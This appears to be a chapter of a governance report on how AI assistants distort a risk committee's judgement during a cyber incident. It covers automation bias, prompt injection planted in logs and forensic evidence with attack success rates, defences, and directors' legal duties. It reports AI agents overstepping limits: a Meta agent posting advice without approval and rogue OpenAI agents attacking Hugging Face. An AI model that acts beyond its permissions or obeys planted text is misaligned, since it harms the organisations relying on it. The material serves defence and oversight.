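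## How does an AI tool distort a committee's judgement?

By Tuesday evening, an analyst has checked the assistant's timeline, a lawyer has checked its deadlines and the insurer's directors have read its summary. These checks help only if the reviewers would notice a mistake, and an AI tool can make mistakes harder to notice.

### Better answers that are more alike

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model. Both groups did the same six tasks, which ranged from spotting phishing emails to matching defences with threats.

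The model helped most with the easier tasks. When shown a legitimate message, 88% of the students with a model recognised it as harmless, compared with 18% of those without one. Students with a model also gave broader answers to open questions. For example, 70% suggested staff training to prevent phishing, compared with 27% of the students without a model.

But the students with a model also gave more similar answers and made some similar mistakes. One hard task asked where redundancy, or keeping spare systems, would help. Redundancy works well against ransomware and against attacks that flood a service with traffic. Students with a model often chose it for skilled long-term intruders or newly discovered software flaws, against which it offers little protection. Some practical ideas, such as fingerprint login, came only from students without a model.

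The study had 21 participants in two convenience samples, so it can't show how much of this the models caused. The similarity is still worrying for a committee, because directors' agreement is evidence when they reach it independently but may amount to a single opinion if they all asked the same model.

### Accepting the tool's answer

Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed automation bias, missing far more malicious emails when the tool had wrongly cleared them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large this effect can be among experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

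| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

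Other studies found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In the phishing trial, Bono also found that analysts did not simply approve the tool's verdicts that an email was malicious. This is only partly reassuring for a risk committee, because most directors' expertise is not in security logs.

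The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A director who questions a slide on the noon call has to interrupt the meeting and wait while an analyst looks for the log entry, so most directors will be tempted not to question it.

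### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta acted on an AI agent's wrong advice and exposed sensitive data inside the company. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, a colleague had asked the in-house agent to analyse a question the employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted this advice there without the colleague's approval.

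For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Futurism reports that Meta classed this as a "SEV1" incident, the second most severe level on its scale. Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the exposure, so the bad advice may not have been the only cause.

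Meta replied that the employee knew the source was automated. The post carried a disclaimer, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they understood this. Meta added that the agent had only answered a question, and that an engineer who knew better or made other checks would have avoided the incident.

That defence is fair up to a point, but it also shows that a disclaimer achieves little, because the employee knew the advice came from a machine and followed it anyway. Labelling slides "AI-generated" may therefore do little to help the insurer's directors unless someone also tells them what nobody has checked.

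An incident like this can also mislead investigators. The system's log might show only that an employee's account changed permissions, which looks like ordinary human error. When the insurer's team asks staff why they made a change, it should also ask whether an AI tool suggested it.

### The first number on the slide

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, even after better evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant's first summary on Monday puts the chance of continuing harm at 5%. By mid-afternoon the evidence supports 40%, but the directors move only to 20%. Under the containment costs used earlier, they would keep the claims agent paused, with an expected loss of $2.2 million at the 40% chance, rather than halt the claims service at a cost of $1.5 million.

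AI tools that check other people's work have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. If the insurer's second assistant reads the first one's conclusion before the logs, its agreement is weak confirmation. But in the same study, suppressing the influence of earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling a judge to ignore all earlier claims has a drawback.

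An AI tool can also mislead people who already have their own estimate. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. Each participant first made a private forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the other half talked to their peers.

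In a study by Parra-Moyano and his co-authors, people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. The researchers think ChatGPT's authoritative, detailed answers gave people a sense of certainty that sceptical colleagues would have challenged.

All the participants forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the result on accuracy depends heavily on how the price moved. If it had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is a more useful warning for a committee because it did not depend on the price.

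### How doubts drop out

Every summary leaves something out, and doubts are easier to cut than facts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Working on the summaries with the model could save analysts effort and make the text more readable and consistent.

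A caveat could be the reason not to restart the insurer's claims agent, but it reaches the director only if the detection tool, the situation report, the slide and the director's own assistant all keep it. If each has an 80% chance of keeping it, the director sees it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Doubts about cause are especially easy to lose. "The transfer followed a login from an unfamiliar address" can become "an unfamiliar login led to the transfer". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) examines how language models drop this kind of caution in some contexts. It warns that automation bias may make this worse, because a fluent explanation seems credible and later steps may build on it.

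The tool can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) describes 2026 experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which participants largely stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. They answered far more questions but got them right less often, and they became much more confident. On Monday, "we don't know yet" was the most accurate answer the insurer's managers could give about the cause, and a committee should want to hear it.

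### Questions that contain their answer

A director who suspects a hacker might ask the assistant, "How did the hacker get the password?" The assistant may answer without mentioning that there might not have been a hacker.

A user's bias can make a model less accurate. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, with three runs for each. The models answered some cases directly, some through a conversation with a simulated patient, and some through a conversation with a patient who had a biased view of the illness. Each model's accuracy differed by at most six percentage points between the first two methods. The accuracy of all six fell markedly with the biased patient, so the drop was due to the patient's bias rather than the conversation itself.

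Simulated patients differ greatly from directors, but a director can also hold a firm view on little evidence. Telling the assistant to be objective may not help much. T. Clifton Green presented work in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) showing that language models were subject to framing effects and overconfidence in financial judgements, even though they could explain those biases. Careful prompting only modestly reduced their tendency to expect past share returns to continue.

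A better question for the insurer is, "Which evidence supports each of the three explanations, and what is missing?" The chair could also have someone ask the assistant to explain why a thief was responsible, then ask in a fresh session why no outsider was involved. If the two answers are equally confident, the committee should not give either much weight.

### When managers and directors use the same model

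Suppose the managers' assistant and the directors' assistant each miss 10% of planted documents. If their errors are independent, both miss the same document only 1% of the time. If the assistants share weaknesses, the second adds less protection. When each has an error rate of *q* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both fail with probability *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both miss the document |
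|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

Buying the second assistant from another developer should lower the correlation, but it won't reach zero if both read the same slides.

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to play every director on a set of simulated boards. They told the members of each board to take one of four attitudes to AI, gave all the boards the same AI analysis, and had the directors vote on 154 business proposals. About half the proposals contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that didn't add up.

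| Simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Uses AI pragmatically | 100% | 77.0% |
| Does not mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical board rejected most of the flawed proposals without rejecting more of the sound ones. The trusting board approved flawed proposals to transfer executive decisions to AI agents at a rate 28 percentage points higher than flawed proposals about ordinary operations. For the pragmatic board, the gap was 36 points. If the insurer's claims department proposes restarting its agent with wider permissions, it will be asking the committee to approve such a transfer.

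The simulation is better evidence of how GPT-4o responds to instructions than of how human directors behave. It is not surprising that the sceptical members checked more carefully, because the researchers told them to stress verification, and Mao and colleagues caution that such agents are not faithful models of people. The result does suggest that a committee should include someone who habitually checks. Companies should be careful about using AI to shortlist directors, because all seven models in the study's hiring test preferred a candidate who trusted AI to a sceptic with the same CV.

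### An AI board and six human ones

If human directors are so easily led, an AI board might seem safer. Researchers at INSEAD and Wharton, two business schools, compared six boards of human executives with one made up of AI chatbots. According to Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, all seven received the same agenda for a two-hour meeting on one business case. Human experts and AI assessors then scored the boards' work on eight criteria:

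- quality of the decision
- how easily the company could carry it out
- collective learning
- directors' participation
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of discussion
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost every criterion. It quoted figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and reached clear decisions with next steps, while the human boards went back and forth over options and made little use of the documents. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* also reports that the AI board lacked interpersonal skills such as building trust and showing empathy, and recommends AI boards as planning tools, not as replacements for directors.

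The scores measure the quality of the meeting, and nobody could check whether the decision would have worked. Some of the assessors were AI systems, which may prefer text that resembles their own, although the human experts reached similar conclusions. The experiment included only one AI board, so it can't show how much an AI board's performance would vary from one meeting to another.

For incidents, the greater difficulty is the fixed set of papers. Quoting figures accurately is a strength when the figures are right, but on Monday morning some of the insurer's figures were wrong, others were missing, and the team was still finding out which. Directors in a crisis also have to decide whether a nervous head of security is holding something back, and the interpersonal skills that the AI board lacked would matter for that. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an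 earlier simulation of the car industry in which AI beat human participants on profitability and market share but struggled with unpredictable events.

The insurer could still use a simulated board to rehearse. A week before a planned exercise, it could show the directors the questions a simulated board generated about the same papers and let them decide whether they would have thought of those questions.

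### What chief executives stop telling their boards

AI can also affect a committee's judgement by changing what the chief executive chooses to share. Ferreira and Li examine this with a mathematical model of a chief executive, a board and the shareholders who choose the board.

The chief executive finds a business problem, such as whether to make an acquisition. Its difficulty, *x*, and her knowledge, *z*, are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. She can solve the problem alone if *x* ≤ *z*, which happens half the time. Otherwise, she can ask the board. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferreira and Li assume that the board can solve any problem, but that helping her distracts it from compliance work.

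When a chief executive asks for help, the board lowers its estimate of her ability, *z*, from 1/2 to 1/3, the average among chief executives who can't solve their problem. An untested replacement would average 1/2, so the board has a reason to dismiss her. To stop her from hiding problems, shareholders choose a somewhat friendlier board that will sometimes keep her even when a better replacement is available.

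In the model, she can also consult AI privately, and the company can't prevent it. The AI can solve a share *κ* of the problems that she can't. The larger *κ* is, the less reason she has to approach the board, so shareholders have to make the board even friendlier, with less monitoring. Because her job is safer, they can also pay her less. She ends up no better off, and the company loses value.

AI that makes the chief executive more capable helps her solve more problems, but it also leads to lower pay and weaker monitoring, so the company's value could rise or fall overall. Giving the board its own AI reduces the loss of monitoring, but reverses it only if AI improves directors' skills much more than the chief executive's.

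This theory is about business deals and has no data on real boards. It is easier for a chief executive to keep quiet about a deal she doesn't understand than about a leak that has legal deadlines and is known to the security team. But the incentive could still affect her in the first hours. At eight o'clock, the insurer's chief executive might ask an assistant whether to stop the claims agent instead of phoning the committee's chair, because the call would show that she is unsure.

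Fixed triggers would weaken this incentive. If every loss of more than 100,000 records goes to the committee automatically, reporting one reveals nothing about her competence. This is an inference from the model, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The table sets four remedies beside the faults they address. None has been through a trial with a real risk committee.

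| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors record a view before seeing the tool's output | Automation bias and anchoring | Tested with people in other settings |
| A second tool argues the opposite | Agreement with the question's framing | Researchers tested a related method on security alerts, without people |
| Somebody samples the raw evidence | Dropped doubts and shared errors | Useful in investigations; only plausible for committees |
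| The tool shows uncertainty as a range | Anchoring and false confidence | Mostly plausible; simulated for security alerts |

The best-supported safeguard is to have directors record their own views before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But the executives in the Nvidia experiment had already made private forecasts, and ChatGPT still made their forecasts worse. A recorded view lets a director see that he has changed his mind, but it doesn't stop him from changing it for a bad reason.

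Before opening the assistant's summary, each of the insurer's directors could spend two minutes writing down the most likely cause, the containment step they prefer and what would change their mind. They would need a short list of confirmed facts, or they would only be guessing. The chair should collect these notes before anyone speaks, because the first speaker can also anchor the others' judgement.

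How a company sets up a second tool's review matters. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that reviewing a conclusion within the same session could introduce new errors. The researchers then built a system that must state a conclusion for a separate session to review, and that needs stronger evidence before it can dismiss an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, with the same underlying model and access to the same evidence. Because the system combined several changes, the improvement can't be attributed to the separate review alone.

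That system looked for the right answer, whereas a tool told to argue the opposite will do so even when the first tool is right. A persuasive argument from the second tool is therefore no evidence that management is wrong. But if it points to a claim document that nobody has opened, the committee has learned something useful. To avoid anchoring, the insurer should have the second tool read the records before it receives the first tool's conclusion, then ask it to explain any difference.

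Sampling is the only one of the four that can expose an omission both tools share. It revealed the missing transcripts in the OpenAI investigation, but directors have much less time than the investigators did. If two of the ten factual statements on a slide have no support in the logs, checking three at random has a 53% chance of catching at least one. Checking five raises this to 78%. The committee should also pick the statement its decision depends on most and ask an analyst to show the log entry that supports it during the call.

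Asking the tool to explain its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A link to the relevant log line is therefore more useful than a long explanation, because the committee can check it quickly.

Ranges have the weakest evidence of the four. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested confidence and uncertainty signals for security alerts in simulation and left a 40-person study for later. Sheikh and Alizai's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention combined the tool's usual accuracy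 with a signal specific to each case, so the trial cannot show whether a range alone would help a committee.

A range would at least show directors when their decision is uncertain. In the containment example, halting the claims service became the best option once the chance of continuing harm exceeded 26%. A pause looks clearly right if the summary gives that chance as 15%, but if it gives a range of 5% to 40%, directors can see that the answer depends on evidence they don't yet have. But a language model can invent a range as easily as a single figure, so the insurer should ask who produced the range and from what evidence. It should also have measured beforehand how often the tool's ranges contain the true value.

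## What if the assistant is itself compromised or unavailable?

So far, the insurer's assistant has made only honest mistakes, but the incident can also affect the assistant itself. An intruder on the network might read the directors' questions, and text planted in the evidence might manipulate the assistant's answers. The assistant might run on the same model as the claims agent it is investigating. It might also be offline, or refuse to discuss an attack, when the committee needs it.

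### An intruder who reads the questions

On Monday morning, the insurer doesn't know whether a thief is still inside its network. Suppose the chief executive asks the assistant how large a ransom the company could afford, and a director asks which server the team will disconnect first. If the assistant stores its conversations on the company's network, the thief could read both questions and learn how much to demand and how long he has. An assistant on a vendor's servers is no safer if staff log in with their ordinary company passwords, because the thief may have one.

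The assistant may also hold information worth stealing. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists internal documents and the credentials an agent uses to reach other services. The survey advises companies to treat outside content as hostile, unlike vetted internal collections with access controls. During a breach, the insurer can't rely on that distinction. If the thief can edit the shared folder where the assistant looks up the response plan, he could replace the outside investigators' phone number with his own.

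### Text planted in the evidence

Investigators have to read what an attacker wrote. A log of failed logins can include whatever username a visitor typed, and a claim document contains whatever the claimant wrote. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection against the investigators' assistant without breaking into anything.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works on security logs. They generated artificial logs, planted text in the records of attacks, and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini. The table shows how often the planted text distorted the model's answer, averaged over four kinds of text.

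| Task | No defence | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a log entry is malicious | 21% | 12% |
| Summarise the incident | 38% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 8% |

The strongest defence combined an instruction to treat log contents as untrusted data with a fixed set of allowed answers. Across all tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages understate the danger, because some kinds of planted text hardly ever worked and a capable attacker would avoid them. The most effective kind distorted 96% of summaries with no defence and 38% with the strongest defence.

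Summarization, the weakest task, matters most to directors because they mostly read summaries. The distorted summaries usually omitted an attack or played it down rather than labelling it harmless, so software that checks only for a false "harmless" verdict would miss nearly all of them.

GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may resist manipulation better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models during general tasks such as coding. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest has had further rounds up to August 2026, so the insurer can ask a vendor for its latest result.

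Success rates are much higher on some other tasks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that planted text succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65%) in which models prepared industrial and compliance documents. The insurer can't adopt any of these figures as its own, because they depend on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as success. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who filed 100 claims would have a 39% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, though text that fails once will probably fail again on the same model.

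*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) shows how planted text can change an investigation's conclusion. The researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses and a misleading note on a disk, then asked an AI agent whether the disk held any pictures classified as rhinos. The agent answered no and cited the note. It couldn't see the photographs because its software had passed it only text. When the researchers tried two models that could see the images, the attack failed on one of them. In another experiment, the model considered that a note might be an attack but obeyed it anyway.

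These were single runs with a small model, so they don't establish success rates. In wider testing, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, and many failed because the model never opened the note. The researchers still conclude that people should treat an assistant's output as a hypothesis to verify.

False statements may be harder to filter out than hidden instructions, because current defences are designed to detect instructions. A thief who wants the insurer to blame its own agent only needs to plant a believable false record. Such records don't always work. In a test cited by Breitinger and colleagues, planted claims that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

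A human reviewer may also miss the problem, because the program that opens the file may not display everything the model read. For any fact the committee's decision depends on, the analyst should therefore use a source the attacker could not have written, such as the storage provider's record of the transfer.

### When a vendor's model examines the vendor's failure

Suppose the insurer bought the claims agent and the assistant from the same vendor, and on Tuesday the assistant concludes that the insurer's own settings caused the leak. The assistant may be right, but the vendor could face compensation claims and lose customers if the model was at fault, so the insurer has good reason to want a second opinion.

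If the assistant and the agent come from the same vendor, the assistant may share the agent's blind spots even if it isn't biased towards its developer. An outage at the vendor could also stop both at once.

A company may not know that it has this conflict. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, it did not know which model had powered them. If it had used an OpenAI model for the analysis, it would have unknowingly used a vendor's model to investigate that vendor's own failure.

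The vendor's account is still worth having, because the vendor may admit mistakes and has records that nobody else can see. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the vendor chooses what its report covers. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's processes for responding to such incidents to a separate review. A customer deciding whether to keep using a vendor might care more about those processes.

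Vendors also revise their descriptions of incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its description to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are acceptable if the company dates and explains them. The insurer should keep every version its vendor sends.

An independent investigator can choose different evidence and test a different explanation, as the outside investigators did in the OpenAI case. But those investigators were only partly independent, because they relied on OpenAI for the transcripts and for the model used to read them.

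The insurer could hire a firm that doesn't sell the vendor's products, let it draw its own sample of sessions, and have it compare the vendor's logs with the insurer's. This costs money and may take days, so the committee could limit the work by asking the firm only whether the evidence supports restarting the agent.

### When the assistant refuses or is offline

The insurer's team may cut off its own assistant by disconnecting the office network or resetting every password, if the assistant depends on either. A hosted model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the incident. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline after three days of availability, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*.

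Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face had a different problem. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried to analyse the attackers' activity log with leading models hosted by outside providers. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not tell a responder from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

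The team then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face recommends this arrangement because it avoids lockouts by a provider's safeguards and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC that the hosted models had also been slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

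Hugging Face estimates that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models before the two companies' teams connected.

For the insurer, a partial refusal could be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice. An assistant might process the ordinary logins, skip the malicious commands and produce a timeline that looks complete but omits the most important hour. The team should have the assistant list every file or entry it declined to analyse.

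The safeguards have a purpose, since attackers in recent breaches have tricked models into helping by posing as defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme to help the company use OpenAI's models for defence. The insurer should apply for any such programme before an incident, because approval during one may come too late.

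Using GLM-5.2 also involved a trade-off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model shortly before the attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and well below those of the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that asked it to write code to exploit software flaws, so it would probably accept most forensic work.

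Publicly known prompt injections never succeeded against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. But when software kept adapting its attacks, they succeeded after fewer attempts than against the closed US models. This comparison covers only one task and one route of attack, but it suggests that a model chosen because it will read hostile evidence may also be more easily misled by that evidence.

Running such a model takes preparation. CAISI used data-centre chips that few insurers own, so the insurer would probably have to rent them. The model may also become outdated, because developers don't always release the next version promptly. Z.ai delayed the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

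### What to prepare, and what it costs

The insurer can make four arrangements before an incident.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account and network for the assistant | Extra devices and licences, and staff time to copy evidence across | Planted text comes across with the evidence |
| Read-only access to evidence | Staff have to save results and carry out every action themselves | The assistant can still reach a wrong conclusion |
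| A second model from another supplier | Another contract and security review, and possibly another company holding customers' data | The same planted text may mislead both models |
| A paper procedure | Time to write, print, rehearse and update it | People cannot read large logs quickly |

The insurer could keep a few laptops that have never joined the company network for the separate account, and give the account its own passwords. Directors should use it from the first call, because switching later won't hide what they have already asked. If the insurer runs a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, it should isolate those machines from the rest of the network. Otherwise an intruder who is still inside could reach the data, even though outside providers can't.

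Read-only access limits the damage from planted text. In the experiments by Breitinger and colleagues, the basic forensic software let the agent read evidence but not change it. Planted text could still alter the agent's conclusion, but it could make the agent write a file or contact an outside address only if the examiner had connected extra tools. Those tools required approval by default, but the examiner could approve every later action with a single click, as a tired analyst might well do. The insurer should leave such tools disconnected and block all internet addresses except those the assistant needs to run.

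A second model may catch what the first one missed. In the public contest, some attacks worked on several families of models, but the organisers also published 95 that worked on Qwen models and failed on every closed model. If the insurer can run the second model itself, it can also serve as the fallback when a hosted model refuses a request or goes offline.

The paper procedure should come first if the budget is tight, because it is the only one of the four that still works when every AI tool is compromised or offline. It could fit on a few pages:

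- phone numbers for directors, responders, lawyers, regulators and key suppliers
- the containment steps that the head of security may take alone, and how to take them without the usual login system
- each reporting deadline and the event that starts it
- a blank timeline with columns for the time, the source and the person who checked the entry

A fallback plan can't replace the assistant's reading speed. At 30 seconds per event, four analysts would need about 35 hours each to read the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. The insurer's committee would have to decide on Monday with most of the log unread, based on the harm it can already see and the cost of a pause, which managers would have worked out in advance. The chair and the head of security should each keep a printed copy of the plan at home, and someone should call every number on it once a quarter.

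## Who is responsible for the decision, and what happens to the records of AI use?

The insurer's directors remain responsible for what they decide about the leak, even if an assistant prepared every paper they read. Shareholders who think the directors failed may sue them, and either side could then use the directors' exchanges with the assistant as evidence.

### What a shareholder has to prove

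Many listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely shape the duties of American directors. If the insurer is one of these companies, its shareholders could bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case about board oversight. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that such a claim alleges a bad-faith breach of the duty of loyalty. The shareholders must show that the directors either never made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks or had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

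Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. If the committee read a warning about the claims agent, asked for a fix and accepted a poor one, it was probably careless at worst. A finding of bad faith would be more likely if the committee had received three monthly reports of blocked bulk exports and never discussed them.

Most of these claims fail before trial. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, so shareholders suing on the company's behalf must first show that too many directors face a serious risk of liability to make that decision fairly. In August 2026, Boeing shareholders who had sued 25 current and former directors and officers after a door plug came off a jet at 15,000 feet failed to show this. An earlier suit over the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 had ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind, but the board had since made reforms, including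 setting up a committee on aerospace safety. Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarizes the legal standard as requiring a good-faith effort, not infallibility.

Delaware courts have taken the same approach to cyber incidents. Troutman Pepper (2021) describes a failed claim against the directors of the hotel group Marriott, in which the plaintiff could not show a complete failure of oversight or a conscious refusal to act. The court also rejected the argument that the directors breached their duties by not disclosing the data breach to the public as soon as Marriott discovered it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Alleging Breaches Of Fiduciary Duty* reports that a judge dismissed similar claims a year later over the attack on SolarWinds, in which hackers reached confidential information belonging to thousands of customers.

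Officers can face more legal risk than directors. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that the court let claims proceed against a drug company's chief executive and chief scientific officer, who allegedly failed to tell the board about known regulatory problems in their areas. The insurer's head of security would face a similar risk if she hid a known weakness in the claims agent from the committee.

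Nobody yet knows how Delaware judges will treat agent failures. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) notes that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026. The first Caremark trial of any kind, over the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, ended only in March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

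Defeating an oversight claim also doesn't end every dispute. A separate federal suit over Boeing's disclosures was still pending when the Delaware court ruled, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains that shareholders often build their claims from the company's own books and records, which Delaware law lets them request. The same records can protect directors, so a committee that keeps almost no record of its work also loses its best defence. Debevoise advises boards to record at the time how they engaged with each reported risk.

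### Relying on an officer or on a tool

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers information from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters that the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), an article about extending this protection to AI, quotes the provision.

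There is a reasonable case for also protecting directors who rely on AI tools. A well-tested assistant may read logs more accurately than a tired analyst, and if the law protects reliance only on the analyst, directors have a reason to ignore better evidence. A company can also choose a tool carefully, as it would an accountant. And if the assistant's timeline is in the company's files, a director could argue that it is a company record.

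One objection to letting directors rely on AI is that software is not a "person". National Law Review's *Does Business Judgement Rule Protect Decisions Based AI* notes that California's version of the law also lists the people on whom directors may rely. Another objection concerns accountability. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that a director can question an officer or outside expert, who has duties and a professional reputation at stake. Raw AI output has no such person behind it, and it usually falls outside the internal controls that make company records reliable.

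On the current wording, the case against extension is stronger. But the insurer can avoid most of the problem by having an officer take responsibility for the output. If the head of security checks the assistant's timeline against the logs and presents it as her own report, the directors are relying on her. Their claim to have relied on her would be weaker if they knew she had only forwarded it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the law does not protect blind reliance, even on experts.

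The same article treats AI monitoring as part of the reporting system that Caremark requires. Directors need to make a good-faith effort to have a model validated and supervised, but they don't have to understand how it works internally. At the insurer, the committee should be able to say who tested the detection tool and what it missed.

### A more direct duty in Europe

Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive gives directors more specific tasks. Management bodies of the companies it covers must approve the measures against cyber risk and oversee how the company carries them out, and their members must take training. EU countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable when the company breaks the directive's rules on those measures.

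Liability under Article 20 does not depend on bad faith, unlike liability under Caremark, though national laws set the details, which the company's lawyers should check. The insurer's Irish subsidiary falls under DORA instead, which also makes the management body responsible for managing technology risk. Directors cannot hand that responsibility to an AI assistant under either law.

### What an assistant leaves behind

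After a traditional emergency call, a company might keep the slides, a few emails and two pages of minutes. According to Goodwin, an AI-assisted meeting can add an audio recording, a full transcript, several drafts of the minutes and a log of every question directors typed. All of it is searchable. An assistant may also store options the committee rejected or that no director read.

Suppose a director of the insurer types "can we delay calling this material?" into the assistant on Monday. The reply lists four options, including waiting until after a bond sale planned for Thursday. She ignores that option, and on Wednesday the disclosure committee decides that the leak is material. A year later, the shareholders' lawyers obtain the log of the exchange.

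| Record | How the shareholders' lawyers could read it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Can we delay calling this material?" | She already thought the leak was material and wanted more time | She wanted to know how long the investigation could reasonably take |
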